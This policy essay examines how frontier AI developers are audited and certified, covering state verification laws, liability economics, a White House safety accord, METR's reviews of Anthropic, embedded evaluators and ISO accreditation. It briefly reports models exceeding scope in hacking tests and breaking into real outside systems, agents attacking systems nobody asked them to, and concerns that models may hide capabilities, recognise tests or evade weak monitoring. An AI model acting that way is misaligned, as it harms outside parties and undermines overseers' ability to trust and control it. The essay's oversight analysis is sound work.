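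A developer that failed to arrange verification could owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These are small sums for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If verification cost $5 million a year, a developer that skipped it might save money even after paying the fine. The fine alone would therefore give large companies little reason to comply, but most probably would anyway, because a public finding that they had broken a safety law could drive away customers and invite stricter rules.

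### Legal advantage

Ball's private governance scheme would reward certified developers with a shield against some lawsuits. Early versions of California's SB 813 offered a similar bargain, but legislators later dropped the shield. Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies such a shield would protect.

Virginia has only ordered a study. Connecticut has enacted a legal advantage, but a much weaker one than Ball's. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026), also known as Public Act 26-100, sets up a pilot that replaces an earlier version in another bill, SB 5. From October 2027, the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. A developer can ask one of them to verify a model, but doesn't have to. The pilot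 ends in March 2031.

In Connecticut, each IVO proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable, and how to measure that risk. For example, one IVO might verify that a chatbot rarely gives dangerous medical advice, and another that a model is unlikely to damage the equipment it controls. The government decides whether to approve each proposal.

The scope that the state approves also determines when a verification counts in court. Suppose an IVO has verified that a chatbot rarely gives dangerous medical advice, and a user is hospitalized after following its advice. If the user sues, the developer can present the verification in court. If the same chatbot wrecks a factory machine, the developer can't use the verification to defend itself, because damage to machinery is outside the approved scope.

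Even within that scope, the verification is only evidence. The law doesn't require the court to presume that a verified developer was careful, so a jury could hear about the verification and still find the developer negligent. In an enforcement action by Connecticut's attorney general or a state agency, the developer can't offer the verification as evidence or base a defence on it.

A developer also can't rely on these rules in a private lawsuit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important, or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. This gives developers that choose verification a reason to act on the assessor's findings. But a developer that disagrees with a required correction may have to choose between making it and losing the legal benefit.

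The benefit may be small, because American courts often let defendants show that they followed recognised industry standards. A developer might therefore have been able to cite a private certificate without any new law. State approval of the IVO could make the certificate more persuasive to a jury, but nobody knows by how much.

The pilot's evaluators will probably have to judge the legal advantage before any jury has considered it. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it opens, and recommend whether to change or extend it. The evaluators may consider how far the industry took part. But before a jury could consider the legal advantage, a developer would have to find an approved IVO and complete a verification, and then someone would have to be injured and bring a case to trial.

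### When certification pays

A developer can decide whether to seek a voluntary certificate by comparing its cost with the liability it would save. The figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose certification costs $5 million a year, and the developer expects to pay an average of $20 million a year in damages, settlements and legal fees. If a certificate reduces that liability by a fraction *r*, certification pays only if

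*r* × $20 million > $5 million

so *r* must be greater than 5/20, or 25%.

The size of *r* depends heavily on the certificate's legal weight. Suppose 60% of the developer's expected liability comes from the kinds of harm the certificate covers. Full immunity for those harms would save the developer all of that 60%. If courts instead had to presume that a certified developer was careful unless the victim proved otherwise, the developer might pay half as much for covered harms. If the certificate were only evidence, as in Connecticut, it might sway a few juries and lower some settlements, perhaps reducing payments for covered harms by 15%.

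| Legal weight of the certificate | Cut in payments for covered harms | Cut in total liability (*r*) | Yearly saving | Saving minus $5 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | 100% | 60% | $12 million | $7 million gain |
| Presumption of care | 50% | 30% | $6 million | $1 million gain |
| Evidence only | 15% | 9% | $1.8 million | $3.2 million loss |

On these assumptions, a developer would buy a certificate that gave it immunity or a presumption of care, but not one that served only as evidence. A certificate of the last kind would have to reduce payments for covered harms by about 42% to be worth buying, which seems a lot to expect when a jury can disregard it.

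The calculation looks worse for the developer when only one state offers the advantage. Connecticut has about 1% of the US population. If lawsuits were spread across the country in proportion to population, only about $200,000 of the developer's $20 million in expected liability would arise there. Even full immunity in Connecticut would save far less than the cost of the certificate. Courts elsewhere might consider a Connecticut verification, but Connecticut can't require them to. The pilot's evaluators must therefore also recommend legislation for mutual recognition between states, where that would be useful.

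The threshold also depends on how much liability the developer faces without a certificate. If it expected to pay $100 million a year, a $5 million certificate would be worth buying if it reduced that amount by just over 5%. If it expected to pay only $4 million, legal protection alone could not justify the price. Courts have not settled who pays for many of the harms that AI can cause, so developers can't be confident in their estimates of liability. Rulings in favour of victims would make certificates more attractive, while a law that protected every developer from lawsuits would remove much of the reason to buy one.

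For the largest catastrophes, even strict liability gives developers too little reason to seek the protection of a certificate, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, or an expected $1 billion a year. If the developer has only $100 billion to pay its victims, its expected liability is $100 million a year, and it would ignore nine tenths of the expected damage when deciding how much to spend on a certificate. A legal duty to accept assessment does not depend on this calculation in the same way.

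A certificate can also bring in money. Avani Desai, who heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, argues that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed it, which safeguards the assessor examined and what the assessor left out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a joint offering by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The offering combines an established type of audit with quarterly technical tests of the agents. If certification brought our illustrative developer $3 million a year in extra profit, it would need to reduce liability by only 10% to pay for itself.

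An assessment can increase a developer's liability. Suppose an assessor warns that a safeguard is easy to bypass and the developer releases the model anyway. If someone then bypasses the safeguard and causes an injury, the victim's lawyers may cite the warning as evidence that the developer knew about the danger. A developer that expects an unfavorable assessment might therefore prefer not to commission one.

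A stronger shield would attract more developers, but it would also reduce victims' compensation and weaken the threat of lawsuits. In the example, immunity saves the developer $12 million a year, much of which would otherwise go to victims. Immunity is worthwhile only if the assessor's standards prevent enough harm to make up for both losses, so it would be most dangerous with a lenient assessor. Connecticut's approach puts victims' rights at less risk, and probably for the same reason gives developers little incentive to join.

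### Public pledge

The White House has relied on a pledge. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Some other reports replace xAI with its owner, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among the six.

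The companies agreed to monitor their models for risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether those controls work. They also agreed to have an independent board committee oversee the findings and each company's response. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

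The accord has no legal force. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) used the phrase "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under the definitions used here, the accord is government-encouraged self-regulation.

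At first the accord had no deadlines either. On 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company agreed to do:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
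- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

If the companies keep to the pledge's dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any audits and before Connecticut has approved any IVOs. But the auditors may have little to do at first. The companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards for safety controls are due, so an auditor who started on time might have no finished standards to check against. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out.

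Desai had already raised a more basic objection in November. The accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise to bring in an outside auditor by hiring a consultant for a week to confirm that certain documents exist, or by having a team of specialists spend three months attacking its safeguards. Desai also warns that a firm might assess safety controls it helped to design, or that an assessment might be so narrow that it leaves out the major risks. In either case, customers might take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

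Desai wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods, and independent review of the assessors' work. Schellman would probably gain business from such rules, since it already offers accredited AI assessments. The objection is still good, and the December commitments do not address it, because they set a date for hiring an auditor but no standards the auditor must meet.

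Defenders of the accord could reply that it is too early to set qualifications for auditors. Some of the people most experienced in testing frontier models work at small research organisations that have never sought accreditation as auditors, and strict rules might exclude them in favour of established firms. Desai partly concedes this, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. Even so, the companies could disclose whom they hired, what they let the auditor examine and how much they paid, without first agreeing on who is qualified.

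The companies' main reason to keep the pledge is probably their relationship with the government. According to ARI, the administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models, so a developer that embarrassed the White House might worry that its next release would be blocked. The threat of federal legislation, which the accord leaves room for, may also help. But developers have abandoned voluntary commitments before, as Anthropic did in 2026.

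A developer that promises to hire an external auditor every year could make the promise harder to abandon by writing it into its published safety framework. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so the promise would have some legal force, though the developer could remove it from a later version.

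## What assessors examine and what they need to see

An auditor hired under a law or a pledge needs different evidence depending on whether the job is to test a model, attack the safeguards around it, check whether the developer kept the promises in its safety framework, or judge whether those promises were strong enough.

### Four objects of assessment

The most familiar kind of assessment covers a model's capabilities and behaviour. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The exercise could measure both whether the model could get the data and how it behaved along the way. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, and its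 actions affected real people and organisations.

AISI ran the exercise without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release, which is normal in such tests. The results therefore can't show whether an ordinary customer could get the model to attack someone. To find that out, an assessor has to examine the safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, points out that Anthropic had disclosed a gap in a classifier, relevant to chemical and biological weapons, that it had overlooked for eleven months.

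An assessor can also check whether a developer followed its own framework, using evidence such as test logs and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. ARI treats judging whether the framework is adequate as a separate job.

Suppose a framework requires the developer to test each model for hacking skills before releasing it to the public. The developer finishes a model in January, immediately lets its own engineers use it, and gives it access to the company's servers and the internet. In March the developer runs the test, finds that the model is dangerously good at hacking, and adds safeguards. It releases the model in April. An auditor checking the developer's conduct would pass the developer, because it tested the model before release and acted on the result. An assessor checking the framework's adequacy would fail the framework, because it allowed a dangerous model to run inside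 the company for two months untested.

Critics have accused Anthropic of leaving such a gap. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, says the company supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains nothing binding on internal use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the company's head, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Illinois's list of required subjects includes internal use, but a developer could still cover it with a vague promise.

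Adequacy is the hardest of these judgements because assessors have so little to measure a framework against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A developer can report good scores on tests of a model's behaviour, but training may just have taught the model to do well on those tests.

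### What different kinds of access reveal

What an assessor can find out depends heavily on what the developer shares:

- **Outputs.** An assessor who can only send prompts and read the answers learns how the model responds to those prompts. It is hard to tell from answers alone whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or whether a safeguard is hiding it, and some models behave differently when tested.
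- **Internal test results.** These let an assessor check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions.
- **Model weights.** The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. An assessor who can work with them could retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which might expose hidden capabilities, or study its internal activity as it answers. But anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a developer might insist that the work happen on its own computers.
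- **Staff.** Employees can explain what the documents leave out, such as whether a test was rushed or why a manager overruled the people who ran it.
- **Incident records.** These show what models have done in real use and in training, including things that nobody thought to test for.

A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, illustrates the value of internal results. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey on the use of the model. METR (2026) found that the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected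 the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Access to documents can be less useful than it sounds. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. In an earlier review of Anthropic, METR (2025) interviewed key employees, received written answers to its questions, and read internal documents, including a draft critique of the company's risk report by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Such a critique would be a good starting point for any outside reviewer.

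Preparing incident records for an assessor can reveal oversights before the assessor reads them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. It had found them by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff then found, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, that the search had missed a set containing a fourth incident, from January.

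Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found no further incidents as serious as the first four. An outside assessor could hardly repeat a search of that size by hand, so it would have to trust the company's AI, use its own, or check a sample.

### How much confidence an audit can give

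In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) try to cover all four objects with one kind of audit. They define it as rigorous third-party work with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against standards that include the developer's own policies, the law and industry best practices. An auditor could therefore criticise a developer for having a weak policy as well as for breaking it.

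The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and broader social harms such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a good result for one part can be misleading. For example, testers might show that a model refuses to help with bioweapons, but thieves could still copy its weights from a poorly protected server and remove the refusals.

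Most current assessments fall well short of this. Brundage and colleagues find that assessors mostly use public information and products. Public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the developer softened a bad result. Developers who share more usually do so under a one-off contract that the public can't read, and they have substantial influence over the work's timing, scope and publication.

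A reader who sees only that a company "passed an audit" can't tell how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and a suggested starting point for all frontier AI |
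| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Greater confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to catch a company that is trying to mislead the auditor | That the company has not seriously deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible |

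Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its AI agents do inside the company. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the developer's description of the monitoring and test the monitoring on a few examples. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the logs and question the engineers who respond to alerts. But the developer could have left some agents out of the logs. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would need a way to detect such omissions, perhaps by independently accounting for what all the company's computers were doing. Nobody can yet do this reliably without exposing the company's secrets.

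So even a very good audit currently depends partly on the developer's honesty. This matters less when a company is merely careless, since its records will probably show its mistakes. An auditor looking for deliberate deception would have much less reason to trust a company's records.

Deeper audits take longer, which matters because their findings go out of date. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report about two months after the report came out. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make some findings misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, in depth, review major releases and incidents as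 they happened, and use software to monitor the rest continuously.

Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that already test or certify AI, including METR and AIUC. These organisations know the practical obstacles well, but they could gain work if governments adopted the proposal.

### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Thomas would put in charge of rules for its members, gives a more modest account of outside assessment. It lists three purposes:

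- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work.
- **Robustness** means testing the same safety claims by different methods, which the assessor chooses.
- **Supplementation** means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

An assessor can confirm a developer's results in several ways. If a developer reports that a model falls just below its threshold for dangerous autonomous research, an assessor might run the same tests again, because small changes in the wording of a prompt can affect the result and the developer may not have tried them. An assessor can instead review whether the tests measure the right thing. A quiz about pathogens might measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking exercise might measure skill at puzzles. But a reviewer who doesn't run the tests won't notice if the developer ran them incorrectly.

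In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, the assessor follows the developer's reasoning from test results to a decision. A common mistake is to treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The review can catch bad reasoning, but documents describe how a safeguard is supposed to work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

In robustness work, outsiders address that problem by attacking the safeguards as a criminal might. In supplementation, the assessor mainly adds expertise the developer lacks, rather than checking the developer's claims. For instance, a developer without a virologist might hire one to design a test. This may make the developer's own testing much better, but it gives the public no independent check.

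The Forum's account covers models, safeguards and the reasoning behind safety decisions, but not regulatory compliance or broader auditing practices. It calls for assessments "where appropriate", letting developers decide when to bring in an assessor and how deep the work should go. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria and change the scope if they find a problem. An auditor who came across evidence of stolen model weights while testing for biological risks could then follow it up, while an assessor hired for a fixed task might have to ask permission.

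The Forum has a reasonable point that rerunning every test takes a lot of time and computing power, which a model far below any danger threshold may not justify. But if only the developer decides which models are far below the threshold, outsiders may never examine the models it misjudges.

### METR's October 2026 review

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what a good assessor can learn from documents alone. The 186-page report covers February to July 2026. METR reviewed the section on *misalignment*, the risk that a model will pursue goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

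Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case for "low" risk into a series of claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It considers severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models and its tests of these ones. It also argues that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if these judgements were wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that the models might be more capable than they appear, or might recognise tests more often than it believes.

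Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contains material missing from the public version. In the Forum's terms, this was a holistic review. Anthropic could have edited the review or blocked its publication, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions.

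METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but its reasons were much less reassuring than Anthropic's. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. If METR is right, the risk could rise quickly as the models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same.

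METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer who saw only the public version would probably have had a higher opinion of the safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. The importance of that admission is easier to see with numbers. Suppose there was a 10% chance, before the review, that the risk was really high. Suppose also that METR would notice a high risk only 30% of the time, and would never raise a false alarm. After a review that found no high risk, the chance that the risk was high after all would be

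(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%

The review would have reduced the chance of a high risk only from 10% to about 7%. If METR could notice a high risk 90% of the time, the same finding would reduce that chance to about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show why an assessor should report how likely it was to find a problem if there was one, as well as whether it found one.

If the law had required only a pass or a fail, Anthropic would have passed, because METR agreed with the company's rating. Officials might never have learned that METR doubted the company's evidence, its monitoring and the review itself.

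### Confidentiality, redaction and publication

Assessors who see trade secrets and dangerous findings have to keep them from leaking. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

The public then has to rely on a report that may leave out the best evidence. In November 2026 METR published a much deeper assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on extensive non-public data. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate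 other AI developers".

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures help readers judge how much they are taking on trust, but readers still can't check METR's reasoning. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a spring pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

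A company can also give a misleading impression through what it chooses to publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

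METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it did not show how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain the company was. Only someone who had seen the private report could have pointed this out.

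METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this uncomfortable conclusion even though Anthropic had a right to redact.

The power to veto a review's publication is more dangerous than the power to redact it, even if the company never uses the veto. Readers can see a blacked-out paragraph, but they may never hear about a suppressed review. If an assessor writes ten reviews and the company vetoes the three most critical, the remaining seven could all be accurate and still make the company look much safer than it is. An assessor that wants its work published might also soften it in advance. METR disclosed that Anthropic had a veto over the October review, which at least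 lets readers take this into account.

Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or a redacted report while giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Someone outside the company could then judge whether its redactions were justified. They also suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

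### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He was worried that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. A promise to slow down is hard to check from outside, because a company could keep training a model in secret.

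Amodei therefore wants every frontier developer to give a team of evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He concedes that Anthropic's own lengthy reports have a basic limit, which Brittney Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

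Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for other companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. It said evaluators should be expert in frontier models and own no shares in the company they evaluate.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have Anthropic equipment and a place to work in its offices. They can also publish their conclusions without Anthropic's veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). This is an improvement on the terms METR had agreed to for its October review, before the new arrangement.

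Chiodo called Amodei's view of what the job requires "extremely naive". He told Krywko that evaluators who get a badge and a desk, and drink with the staff on Friday nights, will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Chiodo's objections are hard to satisfy together, since he also thinks auditors mainly need access to people. An evaluator who talks to engineers every day will learn more than one who reads their documents, but will probably come to like some of the engineers. Companies could reduce this problem by replacing evaluators regularly, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor, in either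 direction.

The critics also object to redaction. Amodei says Anthropic would keep the right to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects companies to redact for political and commercial reasons rather than technical ones.

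METR's November assessment gives some support to both sides. Anthropic gave largely commercial reasons for the redactions, as Edwards predicted, and the redactions covered most of the best evidence. But METR still published its main conclusions and told readers that the evidence was missing. Amodei's distinction may be difficult to apply. If the evidence for an unfavourable finding is a chart of how quickly the company trains its models, the company could call the chart proprietary, and readers could not tell whether that was the real reason for removing it.

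The comparison with banking has a more basic weakness, because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't make them leave. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but its staff still have them.

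Amodei has since partly answered the objection about authority. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation. If Congress made these evaluators compulsory, a developer could no longer end the arrangement when it disliked the findings. The law would still have to specify who chooses the evaluators and who decides whether a redaction protects a genuine secret or hides an embarrassing result.

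## How assessors are accredited, designated or licensed

Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and Accenture as embedded evaluators, and nobody outside the company had to agree that they were qualified. A town that sends its drinking water to a laboratory usually has more assurance, because an official body has already visited the laboratory, watched its staff work and confirmed that they can measure lead accurately. AI has the beginnings of a similar system, but it mostly covers firms that audit companies' procedures and includes few of the people who test models.

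### The chain of trust

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had earned a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The certificate came at the end of a chain:

1. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology (IEC) wrote the standards. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the developer, and other standards cover the assessor and the accreditor.
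2. ANAB, an American accreditation body, examined Schellman, the assessment firm that Avani Desai heads, and accredited it to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.
3. Schellman audited Anthropic and issued the certificate.
4. Anthropic could then show the certificate to customers, who had no need to inspect the company themselves.

ISO doesn't certify anyone, and in many countries an assessor can sell ISO certificates without accreditation. Careful customers therefore look for the accreditor's mark as well as the assessor's.

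An accreditor checks an assessor's competence, impartiality, methods and records. To judge competence, it reviews the auditors' qualifications and observes them on a real audit. To judge impartiality, it asks who owns the assessor and whether the assessor also sells advice. A firm that helps a company design a management system must wait at least two years before certifying that system. The accreditor also checks whether the assessor's teams follow a consistent method and whether someone outside the audit team makes the final decision. Finally, it tries to trace each conclusion in past files back to the evidence.

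Accreditation lasts up to five years, and the accreditor must revisit the assessor at least every two years. If it finds problems, it can demand corrections, reduce the accreditation's scope, or suspend or withdraw it. Withdrawal may force the assessor's clients to pay another firm to certify them again.

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another rather than being accredited by a higher authority. About every four years, a team from other countries' accreditation bodies visits each body and watches it assess an assessor. Bodies that pass can join an arrangement whose members accept each other's accreditations. In January 2026 a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over this arrangement from two older organisations. Its first members included 156 accreditation bodies, according to ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body. UKAS, the British body, describes the principle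 in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". A customer in Madrid can therefore rely on a certificate from an American assessor.

Accreditors may be lenient with bodies that will later evaluate them. But like the nuclear utilities, they also have a reason to be strict, since one careless member could make customers distrust all members' certificates.

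### Certifiers, inspectors and laboratories

An accreditation covers only one kind of work. ISO and IEC publish a separate standard for each kind of assessor:

| Standard | Kind of assessor | What the assessor does | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Management-system certifier | Audits whether an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them | Checking that a developer reviews risks before each release |
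| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifier | Decides whether a product meets fixed requirements, and may keep checking it afterwards | Awarding a safety label to a chatbot |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection body | Examines a particular item or site, often using professional judgement | Examining the security of a data centre that stores model weights |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratory | Runs tests and reports the results, with their uncertainty where relevant | Measuring how often a model helps with a dangerous experiment |

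Accreditation for one kind of work says little about an assessor's ability to do another. Schellman's accreditation to certify management systems doesn't show that it could measure how accurately a model answers virology questions, and a laboratory with that ability might be unable to audit a company.

Product certification is closest to what most people understand by a "certified" AI system. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) suggested it for a public-interest AI label. A developer would first assess itself, and then a certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 would decide whether to award the label. But product certification requires written requirements for the product, and nobody has agreed on these for frontier models.

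Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is closest to laboratory work. An accredited laboratory has to show that its method measures what it is supposed to measure, and it usually takes part in comparisons where several laboratories test identical samples. If nine of them find about 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the tenth finds 40, the tenth has to explain the difference. Frontier evaluators have no routine comparison like this. The deep audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would be even harder to accredit, because they combine the work of all four kinds of assessor.

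### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and the effects on people, assign responsibilities, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. The company decides which of its activities the management system covers, so a developer could include the products it sells and leave out experimental models used only by its own researchers.

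A company can earn a certificate with weak procedures, much as a developer can pass an audit against a weak safety framework. If a manager reviewed a model that was dangerously good at hacking, accepted the risk and recorded the decision, a certifier might find nothing wrong, because the standard sets no limit on a model's hacking ability.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a report for CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on interviews with 15 specialists in AI auditing, testing, standards and training. Many of them made similar complaints, criticising ISO/IEC 42001 for checking whether a process exists but not how good it is. One auditor said that a company could meet some criteria by doing very little or an enormous amount, and added, "I could build a Walmart between the two".

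Eighteen months after Anthropic announced its certificate, it disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Schellman had audited how Anthropic managed AI in general, before those models existed, so the break-ins don't mean that the auditor made a mistake.

Firms that certify AI management systems used to work only under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which also applies to audits of factory quality control and environmental management. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for these firms, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. It should make it harder for a firm with no knowledge of AI to get accredited. But even an excellent auditor who applies ISO/IEC 42001 is still checking procedures, which can't show that a model is safe.

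### Four ways to admit an assessor

Assessors can gain official standing through accreditation. Governments can also register them, designate them for a particular role, or require them to hold a licence.

| Route | Who decides | What the assessor must show first | Can others do the work without it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A public agency keeps the list | Often just its identity, services and methods | Depends on the law | California's AB 1405 |
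| Designation | Government | That it meets the government's criteria for the role | Depends on the law | California's SB 813; notified bodies in the EU |
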